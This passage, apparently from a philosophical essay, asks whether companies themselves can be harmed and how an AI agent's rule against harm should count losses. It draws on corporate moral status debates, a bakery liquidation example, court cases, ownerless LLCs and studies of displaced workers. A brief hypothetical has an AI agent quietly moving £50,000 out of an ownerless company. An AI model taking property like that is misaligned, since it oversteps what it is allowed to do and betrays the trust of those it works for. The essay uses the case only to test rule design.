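These awards show that a court can recognise non-financial harm to a company. *Compensation for non-material damage caused to legal entities in the decision-making practice* (Pavelek and Zajíčková, 2023) reports that the European Union's Court of Justice does so too. The awards are weak evidence that a company matters for its own sake. In *Comingersoll*, the European Court of Human Rights reasoned that the right to a timely hearing would not be effective unless it could award companies this kind of compensation. That is a good reason to compensate a company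 even if it is not a moral patient.

The judges also accept limits to this view. The European Court of Human Rights' *Magyar Tartalomszolgáltatók Egyesülete and Index.hu Zrt v. Hungary* distinguishes a company's commercial reputation from an individual's social reputation, which can affect that person's dignity. Even Judge Rozakis accepted that the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that protect life and forbid torture may not apply to companies.

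Collins argues that an emotion can belong to a group if a member feels it within, because of and while performing their role, and while taking the group's point of view. In her example, a lecturer who privately does not care about university rankings may still feel humiliated as a member of staff when their university drops in them, and Collins thinks this humiliation is the university's. On this view, the anxiety of Comingersoll's managers could have been partly the company's own.

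One objection is that only one person feels anything, so giving rights to two parties would be double counting. Collins agrees that there is just one feeling, but says the emotion also includes beliefs and attitudes that come from the group. Even so, only the lecturer feels bad. Collins claims little for such rights, and finds it plausible that the rights of individuals are always more important. Her account also does not protect a company with no staff or directors left, since nobody remains to feel anything on its behalf.

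### Leffler's argument against equal status

Leffler argues in the opposite direction, from how we may treat companies to what they are. Older critics of French said that if companies were moral agents they would also be persons, with the rights of persons, which would be absurd. Leffler avoids the disputed word "person" and argues as follows:

1. We owe standard agents an important kind of moral concern.
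2. We do not owe companies that kind of concern.
3. Therefore companies are not standard agents.

A standard agent has the same type of psychology and mental states as a human being. To support premise 1, Leffler gives three examples of the concern he has in mind: we should respect such agents' ability to govern themselves, take account of their welfare, and not punish them too harshly. To support premise 2, he argues that companies differ from standard agents in all three respects.

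On self-government, most people think that companies should not vote or join political parties. On welfare, Leffler imagines a president who has to settle a wage dispute. The workers want a 5% rise, and the companies want to keep the money to invest. Winning would satisfy each side's desires equally, and the decision would not affect long-run profits, employment or the size of the economy. Leffler thinks the workers' desires should obviously count for more.

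In Leffler's example about punishment, a man spreads misinformation about the climate and drives a car that burns a huge amount of fuel. He may deserve anger, but killing or maiming him would be monstrous. If a coal company pollutes too much and spreads the same misinformation, however, the state may shut it down or split it up. Leffler regards these measures as the corporate equivalents of killing and maiming, and thinks they would be acceptable even if the company did no more damage than the driver.

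Silver had already suggested that what we owe to a being depends on what kind of thing it is and what it cares about. On this view, if companies care about their assets and profits but not about staying alive, we can give them the same sort of moral concern we give people and still treat them differently.

Leffler replies that the treatment is worse, not just different. Equal status allows some unequal treatment, but only if a relevant difference justifies it. Children, for example, cannot vote because they are immature, and they gain the vote when they grow up. Leffler says no comparable difference separates the companies from the people in his examples.

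That reply is not fully convincing for the coal company. Someone who agrees with Silver can say that the driver wants to go on living while the company may not care, so closing it would be nothing like killing him. The wage dispute is harder to explain away, because the companies are assumed to want the money as much as the workers do. If their desires still count for less, companies have a lower status than people, but the example does not show that their desires count for nothing. A president who could satisfy them without making anyone worse off might still have a reason to do so, although it is hard to imagine this without also thinking of the shareholders.

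Leffler thinks that companies have a lower moral status than people because they lack conscious experience. He compares them to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. He allows that companies may still be "notable", meaning that they deserve some notice but how we treat them can depend on our own interests. People are "respectable", so their rights and welfare limit what others may do to them. A firm that loses out to competitors because its toothpaste tastes bad may be notable, but we can let it go under. Leffler therefore disagrees with Vaidya less than it first appears, since he rejects equal status for companies but not every kind of moral standing.

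### Whether agency settles what a firm is owed

Silver and Leffler both connect what we owe companies to what companies are. Schwartzman and Walt (2017), in *Morality, Ontology, and Corporate Rights*, argue that this is a mistake. They say that being an intentional agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to have moral status, and that which rights a company has, if any, is a question for moral theory.

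If they are right, showing that Harbour has beliefs and desires does not show that anyone owes it anything. Leffler's argument also becomes less secure, because we might owe companies less than people for reasons unrelated to their minds. Someone writing a rule for an AI agent would then be able to decide whether to include companies in the protected class without first working out whether a company thinks, though they would still need a moral reason for the decision.

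A theory that bases moral status on agency may also give companies too many rights. Hasnas, in *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?*, argues that if companies meet Pettit's conditions for being responsible agents, they should have the vote in a liberal democracy. Lovett and Riedener imagine a lawyer for Standard Oil, the American oil giant, pleading that the company has a right to life like any human being. They argue that if agency is the source of moral rights, the lawyer has a point, since breaking up the company ends its agency. If welfare is the source, companies have either all the rights that people have or none, depending on whether they can have welfare. A graded theory like Vaidya and Menon's might avoid this dilemma if it can explain why a lower grade of moral status brings some rights and not others.

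### Moral status and competition

Full moral status would not by itself give companies a claim against competition. A sole trader, as a human being, has full moral status, but few people think this entitles her to keep her customers. A company with the same status or less would need some further reason to be entitled to more than she is.

Lovett and Riedener make this more precise with a theory of claims. Someone has a claim on you only if they have a legitimate interest weighty enough to put you under a duty, which usually means it greatly outweighs the legitimate interests on the other side. A job applicant would benefit if nobody else applied, but the others have just as much interest in applying, so the applicant has no claim that they stay away. If Harbour has an interest in selling bread to the town, its rival has one too, assuming the rival is also a company. Giving companies moral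 status therefore adds an interest to both sides, and the customers still have an interest in cheaper bread.

Silver asks whether we would have to buy a company's inferior products to keep it in business, and says the answer may still be no. He also sees nothing wrong with companies growing as large as they like, until they can use a monopoly to overcharge consumers.

A rule against harm is different because it may forbid an act that nobody has a claim against. If losing profits harms Harbour itself, the rival would still have harmed a person even if it paid the shareholders £200,000, settled all of Harbour's debts and found the 12 employees better jobs.

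## The view that only the people behind a firm are harmed

On the derivative view, a firm is harmed only in the sense that people connected with it are harmed, so their losses are the only ones to count. A rival who fully compensated all of them would therefore have harmed nobody.

### Agents without full rights

People can hold this view and still think that a company is more than a collection of individuals. Christian List and Philip Pettit believe that companies really do have beliefs and goals, but they also accept normative individualism, the principle that only individuals matter for their own sake. On this principle, a company should have whatever rights serve individuals and no others. According to *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), List and Pettit conclude that companies should have legal rights and responsibilities, but more limited rights than a human being has.

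List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, explains this by distinguishing two ways of having a right. Someone has a right non-derivatively if they have it because they matter for their own sake, as human beings do, and derivatively if they have it because it serves something else that matters. Doctors, for example, have certain professional rights because this makes society better off. Companies can have derivative rights to own property, employ staff, make contracts and go to court, since they could not do their work otherwise. List denies that companies have any non-derivative rights.

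This view depends on a test for who matters morally, and List considers several. Requiring membership of the human species would exclude animals, while requiring only agency would include British Petroleum and self-driving cars. The ability to make and follow moral judgements would include some companies but exclude the great apes. List settles on the potential for conscious experience, at least as a necessary condition, and thinks companies lack it. Consciousness seems to need massive, fast feedback of the kind found in the human cortex, and a company's committees have nothing like it. The philosopher Ned Block's imaginary case, in which each person in China acts as one neuron, would be an exception, but no real company is organised this way.

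The science here is unsettled, and List refers readers to Eric Schwitzgebel, who has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. A more abstract worry is that if an agent is anything that keeps its beliefs and aims in order, then a human being is only one size of agent among several, and it may seem arbitrary to count only that size. List's test provides a reason for doing so, because human beings have experiences and, as far as anyone can tell, boards of directors as such do not.

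The business ethicist Patricia Werhane also denies that companies are moral persons, but her reason is that they can act only through people. If everyone at Harbour walked out, the company could no longer do anything. She calls companies secondary moral agents and allows them secondary moral rights, which derive from the rights of the people who make them up and never take precedence over those people's rights. She thinks full moral personhood would give companies too much power. But she still wants to hold them responsible for what they do, and mentions the East India Company as a warning of what can happen otherwise.

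List and Werhane both want to be able to blame companies without granting them everything that people are owed. *Denying Corporate Rights and Punishing Corporate Wrongs* traces this strategy to early work by Thomas Donaldson and argues that its aim is good but that its defenders' versions of it fail. They need to explain why something that can bear duties should not also have rights of its own. List holds that consciousness is necessary for mattering morally but not for responsibility, which would explain this if it is true.

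These arguments support the conclusion that a setback to a company does not matter in itself. They do not prove the stronger claim that things cannot go badly for a company, but the weaker claim is enough for someone deciding what a rule against harm should cover.

### Dividing the bakery's losses

Harbour's failure shows how the counting works. Before the rival opened, the business was worth £550,000. Its creditors were owed £350,000 of that, and the shares were worth the remaining £200,000. In the liquidation its assets fetch only £240,000. If the liquidator's costs of £20,000 and unpaid wages of £20,000 are paid first, £200,000 is left to pay the other debts of £350,000, or about 57p in the pound.

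| | Stake before | Received | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | £300,000 | £171,429 | £128,571 |
| Suppliers | £50,000 | £28,571 | £21,429 |
| Shareholders | £200,000 | £0 | £200,000 |
| Total | £550,000 | £200,000 | £350,000 |

The creditors together lose £150,000 and the shareholders £200,000. These losses add up to £350,000, the amount by which Harbour's value fell, from £550,000 to £200,000. Recording £350,000 as the people's loss and another £350,000 as the company's would count the same loss twice, giving a total of £700,000. Similarly, a thief who takes £100 from a couple's joint account has not cost the couple £100 and the account another £100.

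The bank is a company too, so on the derivative view its £128,571 loss must fall on people, most likely its shareholders. Companies often own other companies, and each layer of ownership creates another chance to count the same money again. If a family had owned Harbour through a holding company, a careless count could include their £200,000 three times, as a loss to Harbour, to the holding company and to the family.

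This argument works well against the idea that a firm's good consists of its assets and profits. It doesn't work against the idea that a firm has an interest in surviving or in fulfilling its purpose, because neither of those is a sum of money that has also been counted as someone else's. Anyone who rejects those interests needs List's argument about consciousness, or a similar one.

The table also leaves out the 12 employees' losses, apart from their back pay. Wages are a cost to Harbour, so the £550,000 never included what a job was worth to the person doing it. Treating the company as the victim would therefore repeat the investors' losses and miss the workers' losses.

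### Whose interests a company's interests are

British company law requires directors to act in the company's interests, which the Companies Act spells out as promoting its success "for the benefit of its members as a whole". The duty therefore need not imply that the company has interests of its own. When a company runs short of money, the people whose benefit counts start to change.

The main authority on this is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA* (2022). In May 2009 the directors of AWA paid a dividend of €135 million to its only shareholder, Sequana. AWA was solvent at the time but had pollution liabilities of uncertain size, and almost ten years later it went into insolvent administration. BTI, which had taken over AWA's legal claims, sued the former directors for ignoring AWA's creditors.

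BTI lost because AWA was neither insolvent nor close to it in 2009, and a real risk of insolvency later was not enough. But the judges confirmed that a company's interests sometimes include those of its creditors as a group. For the majority, this happens once the directors know, or ought to know, that the company is insolvent or nearly so, or that an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. Directors should give creditors' interests more weight as the company's position worsens. Once an insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, those interests are paramount, because the shareholders no longer have anything of value at stake. Lord Reed, in a passage quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, based the rule on "a shift in the economic interest in the company".

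Suppose that Harbour owes £350,000 and its assets would fetch £300,000 today, ignoring costs. The directors could spend what is left on opening a café, which would have a one-in-five chance of raising the value of the assets to £500,000 and a four-in-five chance of reducing it to £200,000. The shareholders would get nothing today, so they would gain from the café, which is worth an average of 0.2 × £150,000 = £30,000 to them. The creditors would get £300,000 today, but with the café they can expect only 0.2 × £350,000 + 0.8 × £200,000 = £230,000.

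The café could be called bad for Harbour because it would lower the average value of the company's assets by £40,000, but that figure is just the creditors' £70,000 loss minus the shareholders' £30,000 gain. The directors of a healthy company can usually ignore the difference between the two groups. Harbour's directors cannot, and the law requires them to consider whose money they would be risking. This is what we would expect if the derivative view were right.

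The legal form of this duty fits this view less well, because directors owe the duty to the company and not to its creditors. That is why BTI had to rely on AWA's own claims. Phillips, Arnold and Kok, in *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA*, also consider the facts of the case unsuitable for settling many of the finer questions about the period before insolvency.

### Who may claim for the loss

If a company's losses fall on the people behind it, one might expect the right to sue to belong to them. Belgium argued roughly this before the International Court of Justice (1970) in a dispute over Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company whose subsidiaries supplied electricity in Spain. A Spanish court had declared the company bankrupt in 1948, and its property was later sold. Belgium alleged that the Spanish authorities had acted unlawfully and demanded compensation for Belgian shareholders.

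Belgium calculated its claim much as in the bakery example. It valued the power plants at $116.2 million and subtracted $27.6 million for the company's bonds and unpaid interest, leaving about $88.6 million. It then claimed 88% of this, the proportion of the shares it said Belgian shareholders held. A single company, Sidro, held more than three quarters of all the shares, so at least two companies stood between the power plants and the human beings behind Sidro's shares.

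The International Court of Justice recorded the argument that the shareholders were the reality behind the company, which was merely a means to their economic ends. It replied that even if this were so, the company existed independently for as long as it lasted, and its interests could diverge from theirs. The Court rejected Belgium's claim on the shareholders' behalf. It did not deny that they had lost money, but held that harming someone's interests creates a duty to compensate only if it also infringes their rights. The rights in question belonged to the company. Shareholders have a few rights of their own, such as the right to vote at general meetings and receive any declared dividend, but Belgium had not based its case on these.

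So the judgment is mostly about who has a justified complaint, and it is compatible with the view that only people were harmed. But anyone who holds that view still has to explain why the complaint should belong to the company if the company itself does not matter.

List's derivative rights offer a good explanation. Suppose an arsonist destroys £100,000 worth of Harbour's ovens just before the company becomes insolvent. If the company sues, the compensation goes into its funds, and creditors such as the bank and the flour merchant are paid before the shareholders. If each shareholder could sue over the fall in the share price, shareholders could take money that ought to go to the creditors first. One fire might also lead to hundreds of lawsuits. Giving the claim to the company is better for the people involved, and this reasoning doesn't assume that the company itself can mind losing its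 ovens.

The UK Supreme Court discussed a similar rule in English law in *Sevilleja v Marex Financial Ltd* (2020). Marex, a financial firm, had sued two companies that belonged to Sevilleja and won more than $5.5 million plus costs. The judge showed both sides a draft of his decision six days before he was due to deliver it. Marex alleged that, from that day on, Sevilleja had more than $9.5 million moved out of the companies' London accounts and into his own control. By the end of the following month, the companies had $4,329.48 between them.

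Marex then sued Sevilleja personally. He argued that Marex's loss reflected the companies' loss, so only the companies could claim. All seven judges rejected this, since the rule against claiming for reflected loss applies to shareholders and Marex was a creditor. Marex also alleged that Sevilleja had wronged it directly by deliberately preventing it from collecting its money. Its position therefore differs from that of an ordinary creditor who loses out because somebody has wronged the debtor. The International Court of Justice had said that such a creditor has no claim.

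The judges disagreed about why shareholders cannot sue. Lord Reed and the majority held that a fall in share value resulting merely from a wrong to the company is not separate damage in law, so the shareholder cannot claim for it even if the company never recovers all its money. Lord Sales, with whom two others agreed, thought the rule's real purpose was to stop a wrongdoer from paying twice, and that courts could do this in other ways. He argued that the shareholder's loss is different from the company's and that the two need not be equal.

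Lord Sales's point limits what the bakery table shows. When a company loses £100,000, its shares may fall in value by £150,000 if investors expect more trouble. The totals for Harbour match because the example values the company at what its creditors and shareholders can expect to get from it. Under a different valuation method the totals might not match, but the losses would still overlap, and it would still be a mistake to add them together.

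### Closures that cost nobody anything

The derivative view is most attractive when a solvent company closes. Suppose a retiring couple own a bakery company with no staff, £90,000 in assets and £10,000 in debts. They put it into liquidation, pay its creditors and keep the remaining £80,000, less costs. The couple wanted to turn their shares into cash and have done so, so nobody has been harmed, although a legal person has ceased to exist.

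Closing a solvent company can still harm people. If the couple had employed six people, those people would lose their jobs even though every bill had been paid. A minority shareholder who wanted to carry on might also lose out. Both losses can count as harms on the derivative view, because harm then depends on what happens to each person, not on whether the company was solvent.

Shell companies, which have few or no assets and do no business, are nearly as easy. If a shell has no creditors, striking it off the register hurts nobody. Sevilleja's two companies were also nearly empty by the end, but they still owed Marex millions. According to Marex, the harm was done when the money left the companies. Dissolving them could have harmed Marex further, because a liquidator can sue on a company's behalf to recover missing money, and that was one way Marex might eventually have been paid. (Marex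 complained that the liquidator had not done this.) An agent that treated every empty company as harmless to dissolve could therefore hurt a creditor.

### Companies with no owners

Charities are harder for this view to explain, because a charity organised as a company has no shareholders. Suppose Harbour had been a charity baking free bread for a food bank, with the same assets and debts. When it failed, its creditors would still lose £150,000, but no investor would own the £200,000 that belonged to the shareholders in the original example.

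If a charity that buys bread for the hungry loses £200,000, the loss seems to fall on the hungry. "The people behind a firm" then has to include the people it serves as well as those with a financial claim on it. This makes the harm harder to add up, because £200,000 worth of bread may matter much more to people who cannot afford any than £200,000 in shares matters to investors. It can also be hard to say who the beneficiaries are, since some of them may not have been born yet. An animal charity's beneficiaries would not be people at all, though List, who thinks that at least some animals matter for their own sake, could include them.

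The most extreme case is a company with nobody behind it. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that buys back all its own shares and so becomes ownerless. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, proposed a way to achieve something similar under existing American law. It uses a limited liability company, or LLC, a form of company that lets its members write most of their own rules. The steps are as follows:

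1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has it adopt an operating agreement under which it will do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines that the software runs on and any rights in the software.
4. The founder resigns, and the LLC carries on without members.

Under a model statute that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But Bayern noticed that this provision is not on the statute's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and concluded that a founder could opt out of it.

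The critic Matthew Scherer thinks courts would never let an LLC continue after its last member had left. Bayern (2019) replies in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* that a founder could avoid the question by creating two LLCs, making each a member of the other, and then leaving both. He adds that the technique needs to work in only one state, because the other states would almost certainly recognise the result. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, discusses variants for Germany, Switzerland and England. LoPucki (2018) credits Bayern in *Algorithmic Entities* with showing that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood. Bayern counts LoPucki among those who reacted with "honest horror".

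If Harbour had been a company of this kind, run by software but with the same debts and assets, its failure would again have reduced its value by £350,000. Its creditors would have lost £150,000 of that. The other £200,000 would have belonged to no shareholder and, unlike the charity's money, would not have been intended for anyone in particular. Bayern suggests that ownerless businesses might charge less because they need not make a profit, in which case customers would lose something when one closed. But if the software would only have let the money pile up, then on the derivative view losing the £200,000 would have harmed nobody.

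That seems to me too quick a way to dispose of £200,000 only if one imagines an owner who is not there.

 Few people would mourn a bank balance that no one was ever going to spend.

Theft from such a company is a more awkward case. Suppose an AI agent moves £50,000 out of its account, and no creditor, customer or supplier ever notices. No natural person is worse off, yet this is plainly theft. List can say that the company has a derivative right to its property because people benefit from a general rule against taking what belongs to companies, even if a particular theft leaves them no worse off. Werhane would find such a right harder to explain, since she derives a company's rights from those of the people who make it up, and this company has no such people. In either case, a rule that only forbade harming people would not stop the agent, so it would need a separate rule against stealing.

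The software that runs a company might one day matter for its own sake. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares AI systems with companies and asks whether AI systems too could have rights and a moral status. If the software running a company were conscious, closing the company might harm the software, as closing a bakery harms the baker, but it still wouldn't harm the LLC.

### Jobs, shared purpose and local ties

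The derivative view can count lost jobs as losses to individuals, because each job belonged to somebody. The bakery table omits them only because it lists financial claims. A fuller count would include each worker's lost pay, time spent looking for work and distress, less whatever the worker gained from a new job. Critics of the view may feel that adding up individual losses misses what is worst about the end of a firm, but lost jobs are not a good example of this.

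Shared purpose is a better example. Suppose Harbour's 12 employees had spent ten years building a scheme to train school leavers as bakers, and after the closure each found an equally well-paid job at a different firm. Their incomes are the same, but the scheme they built together is gone. Lovett and Riedener argue that individuals have some distinctively collective interests, including an interest in taking part in successful collective action. Each of the 12 has lost their part in a shared success that none of them could have had alone.

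If this is right, the derivative view can include shared purpose, but multiplying one worker's loss by 12 would give the wrong total. When one baker leaves, the scheme continues and the other 11 lose little, but when all of them leave, each loses the scheme and the colleagues as well. The total is still a sum of individual losses, but calculating it requires knowing what happened to the group. *Social groups and normative individualism* similarly includes groups in the analysis of what happens to people, but calls it "metaphysically wacky" to treat them as beings that suffer injustices over and above any individual.

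Local ties can disappear even when everyone acts freely. A thousand people might each save £50 a year by buying the rival's bread, though each would have paid £60 a year to keep Harbour open as a place to meet the neighbours. No single customer's shopping decides whether Harbour survives, so each does better by switching, whatever the others do. If Harbour then closes, each is £10 a year worse off than if they had all stayed, a total loss of £10,000 a year that appears in neither company's accounts.

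In a real town the figures would differ from person to person, even though it is natural to call this a loss to the town. A retired customer who came in every morning to talk may lose far more than £60 a year, while a family that never stopped to chat saves £50 and is better off.

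## Who loses, and how much, when firms fail or are taken over

An agent that counts only harm to people needs some way to tell how much they will lose. Economists have followed hundreds of thousands of workers through layoffs and bankruptcies, and their results suggest that a firm's troubles are an unreliable guide to people's losses. The agent therefore can't simply assume that if Harbour does badly, the people behind it will too, though that would be the easiest method.

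### Pay after a mass layoff

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1992), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan used official records of quarterly pay from 1974 to 1986 for 5% of employees in Pennsylvania. They compared 9,568 people who left their employers between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. All had worked for their employers since at least 1974.

People who leave a job may differ from those who stay, for instance because employers tend to dismiss their least productive staff. So Jacobson and colleagues looked separately at people who left firms in deep trouble, where the workforce had shrunk by more than 30% from its peak in the late 1970s, because a firm that cuts that many jobs has to let productive workers go too.

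Like anyone who measures harm, they had to choose a baseline. They defined the loss as:

E(y | D_s = 1, I) − E(y | D_v = 0 for all v, I)

Here y is the worker's pay at some date, and E is its expected value. D_s = 1 means the worker lost the job in quarter s, and D_v = 0 for all v means the worker never lost it during the years covered. I is the information available some years earlier, before the events that led to the job loss began.

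The baseline is therefore a job that lasts, which overstates the security of a job at a failing firm. Suppose a rival's success closes a weak bakery in March, but the bakery would have closed in December anyway. Measured against this baseline, the bakers' loss lasts for years, although the rival only made it start nine months earlier.

Workers from the firms in deep trouble began to earn less than expected about three years before they left. Six years after leaving, they still earned $1,500 a quarter less than expected (in 1987 dollars), a loss of 25% of their old pay, and showed little sign of catching up. Workers who left healthier firms recovered within three to five years. The 25% figure leaves out some of the people who lost most, because it excludes anyone who went a whole calendar year without pay. They were excluded because the records do not distinguish the unemployed from people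 who had retired or moved to another state.

If a successful rival hired the people its success put out of work, that would reduce their losses, but probably not eliminate them. Displaced factory workers who found a new job in the same narrow industry still earned 20% less than expected six years later, while those who left manufacturing earned 38% less. Jacobson and colleagues also estimated that a stronger local job market would have reduced the average long-term loss by only 30%. In the version published in 1993, they add that the worker's age and sex made little difference.

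Later studies found somewhat smaller losses. Couch and Placzek (2010), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited*, used similar records for Connecticut and found that workers' earnings fell by more than 30% at first and were still down by up to 15% six years later. They attribute Pennsylvania's larger losses to the unusually high proportion of its workers who claimed unemployment benefits, since claimants suffered most of the losses in both states.

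Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied people in Washington State who lost their jobs during the Great Recession. Five years later, they earned 16% less than similar people in stable jobs. Most of the loss came from hourly wages, which fell at the time of the job loss and then recovered slowly.

### Deaths after a job loss

Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched Pennsylvania men's pay records to national death records from 1980 to 2006. Among men with long service, death rates in the year after a job loss were 50–100% higher than expected. The difference shrank quickly, but twenty years later their yearly risk of death was still 10–15% higher.

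The first-year percentages are large partly because few men of working age die in any year. If 4 in every 1,000 would normally die, an increase of 50–100% means 2 to 4 extra deaths. The later increase is smaller but lasts much longer. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that, if it continues, a man who loses his job at 40 can expect to live 1 to 1.5 years less.

These men had spent years with one employer, in a state with severe unemployment in its western half. A 20-year-old who loses a bakery job in a busy town has less reason to worry. But for some workers, the worst effect of a firm's troubles may not be recorded in any accounts.

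### Pay after a bankruptcy

*Employee Costs of Corporate Bankruptcy* (Graham, Kim and colleagues, 2023) looks at company failures more directly than studies of mass layoffs do. Employees earned 13% less in the first full calendar year after their firm's bankruptcy. Their losses from the bankruptcy to six years afterwards had a present value of 87% of a year's pay, equivalent to losing that amount at the start.

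In a 2022 working paper, Graham and colleagues studied 130 bankruptcies of American public companies between 1992 and 2005, and about 234,000 people who worked for those companies. They paired each bankrupt company with one that had not gone bankrupt, usually in the same industry, with a similar market value, profitability and number of employees. They then compared workers in the same industry, county and year. This removes the effect of a recession that hits a whole industry or county, but a bankrupt company may also have had problems that its pair did not share.

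The researchers deliberately did not match the companies on debt. On average, debt made up 57% of the bankrupt companies' market value, compared with 32% at the others. This suggests that heavy borrowing played a part in many of the failures. A cheaper rival might take the same number of customers from two bakeries and bankrupt only the one with a large loan. The size of the harm would then depend partly on its directors' decision to borrow.

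The 87% also depends on how much weight later losses get. Economists usually give them less weight than earlier ones, but Graham and colleagues give them more, using a discount rate of −7.4% a year after inflation, because workers cannot insure themselves against this kind of loss. With an ordinary rate of 3.34%, their estimate before unemployment benefits falls from 89.5% of a year's pay to 66%.

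If each of Harbour's 12 employees earned £25,000 a year and lost 87% of a year's pay, they would lose £21,750 each, or £261,000 in total, compared with the £350,000 the company's investors lost. The employees might well lose more, because workers at small firms tend to have larger losses. In a separate sample of 235 private companies, Graham and colleagues found losses about three times as large, which would mean £783,000 for Harbour's employees, more than twice what the investors lost. These figures are rough, because all of this evidence is American and most of those companies were probably far bigger than a bakery, but they show how much an agent could miss by looking only at the value of the company.

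Bankruptcy in the United States often means reorganising a company's debts, not closing it. Only about a fifth of the cases ended in liquidation, closure or a second bankruptcy. Many workers also leave healthy companies. Three years after the bankruptcy, 32% of employees were still at the bankrupt company, compared with 43% at the company it was paired with. An agent that blamed itself for every departure from a failed firm would therefore greatly exaggerate the damage. But an earlier draft by Graham and colleagues (2019) found larger losses at small firms that eventually went into liquidation, so it does matter whether the firm survives.

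### Investors can spread their losses

How badly a company's failure hurts a shareholder or creditor depends on how much of that person's wealth was tied up in it. A pension fund that owns a few shares in each of 500 companies can lose its entire stake in one of them without its members noticing. A flour merchant who sold half of his flour to the bakery Harbour could go out of business as well. If Harbour's shareholders are a family with most of their savings in the bakery, they are in a similar position.

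Most workers have only one job, so they cannot spread their risk as the pension fund does. In theory, they should therefore demand higher pay from companies that are more likely to fail. Graham and colleagues find some evidence that they do, and estimate that when a company's credit rating falls from AA (very safe) to BBB (less safe), the extra pay costs it up to 2% of its value. Some workers are thus partly compensated in advance for what they would lose if the company got into trouble. But the extra pay does not always cover what workers later lose, according to the Chicago Fed's *Companies with High Distress Risk Pay Higher Wages* (2022), a summary of the same research.

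### Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery

A takeover usually benefits the target's shareholders, but its effect on everyone else is less clear. A recent example is Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, the American media company that owned HBO and CNN.

On 5 December 2025, Warner agreed to sell its film studios and streaming business to Netflix for $27.75 a share. Three days later, Paramount offered Warner's shareholders $30 a share in cash for the whole company. These dates and prices come from *Paramount Skydance's $110 Billion Acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that worked on Paramount's side. Warner's leaders repeatedly backed Netflix, until Paramount raised its offer to $31 and Netflix declined to improve its own. Warner and Paramount signed an agreement on 27 February 2026. The deal closed on 6 October (Grantham-Philips, *Paramount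 completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*, 2026), and the merged group took the name Skydance.

The bid was therefore hostile in December and friendly by the end of February, after Paramount raised it by a dollar a share. An agent with a rule against hostile takeovers would have had to refuse to work on it in December but could have helped in February, even though Warner's employees faced much the same prospect of working for Paramount in both months.

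The shareholders' gain depends on which earlier share price the offer is compared with. According to TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Shareholders Approve Paramount Merger*, Paramount's offer of $31 a share was 147% more than the "unaffected" price of $12.54, the share price before takeover news moved it. Inside Arbitrage's *Paramount Skydance to Acquire Warner Bros. Discovery in a $110 Billion Deal* (2026) puts the premium at 10.05% over the last closing price. Warner had about 2.51 billion shares, so the gain was about $46 billion by the first comparison and $7 billion by the second. The larger figure better measures what shareholders gained from the whole contest, since by February the share price already reflected the bidding. But Paramount's offer did not cause all of that gain, because the shareholders would have gained from Netflix's offer too.

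Warner's shareholders approved the merger in April, but in a non-binding vote they opposed the payout due to its chief executive, David Zaslav. Axios' *Warner Bros. Discovery shareholders approve Paramount Skydance deal* (2026) reports more than 1.4 billion votes against the payout and 307.7 million in favour. Axios puts the payout at $500 million or more, and TheWrap puts it at $887 million.

### Where the gain comes from

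Shareholders gain when a bidder pays a high price for their company. The bidder may pay it because it expects to run the company better, but in 1988 the economists Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers suggested that some of the gain may come from workers and suppliers. Many employees accept modest pay early in their careers on the understanding that the company will pay them well later. A supplier may buy machines that are useful to only one customer because that customer has always been loyal. These promises aren't in any contract. The old managers keep them because they want people to go on trusting them, but a new owner can break the promises and keep the savings.

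If so, a takeover could make the company more valuable without creating any value overall. The layoff studies offer some indirect evidence. If displaced workers had mainly lost the well-paid later part of their careers, one might expect them to start on low pay elsewhere and then get faster rises. Jacobson and colleagues found that their pay grew no faster than it would have at the old firm. Lachowska and colleagues found that only 17% of the losses came from leaving employers that paid everyone well. Much of what workers lose when their jobs disappear may therefore go to nobody, which is worse than a transfer. But these studies cover mass layoffs, not takeovers, and a new owner can also cut the pay of people who keep their jobs.

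It is too early to know who will lose from the Warner deal. Skydance aims to save at least $6 billion a year within three years, according to EconoTimes' *Skydance Targets $6 Billion in Synergies as Merger Job Risks Emerge* (2026). At that rate, the savings would match the larger estimate of Warner shareholders' gains in less than eight years. Some of the planned savings come from offices, technology and procurement. Giving up an unneeded office is a real saving, but paying a supplier less for the same work only moves money from the supplier to Skydance.

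The number of jobs at stake is disputed. *Skydance Plans Broad Layoffs* (2026), citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that as many as 8,000 jobs could be cut, about half of Warner's workforce in the United States and Canada. The figure comes from one unnamed source. Aurum (2026), in *Warner Bros Layoffs Could Hit 8,000 as Skydance Hunts $6B*, reports that Skydance disputes the figure and says it has never disclosed a target for job cuts. A Los Angeles County analysis estimated that about 4,500 local film and television jobs could disappear over three years, with the caveat that this was not a forecast of layoffs. Confirmed cuts are much smaller so far. Manfredi (2026), in *Skydance Games Cuts Staff Amid Reorg One Month After Warner Bros. Merger*, reported at least 25 in the games division, and some other employees have taken voluntary buyouts.

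Skydance's shareholders have done badly too. The company has nearly $87 billion of debt, and its shares fell by more than 30% in the two months after the deal closed. One possible reason, among others, is that Skydance paid too much, in which case part of the gain to Warner's shareholders came from Skydance's.

Governments can limit some of these losses. To settle a lawsuit by California, Skydance agreed to make at least 30 films a year for five years and to keep both studios' lots in Los Angeles. The agreement gives film crews some protection but doesn't guarantee anyone's job.

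### What customers gain

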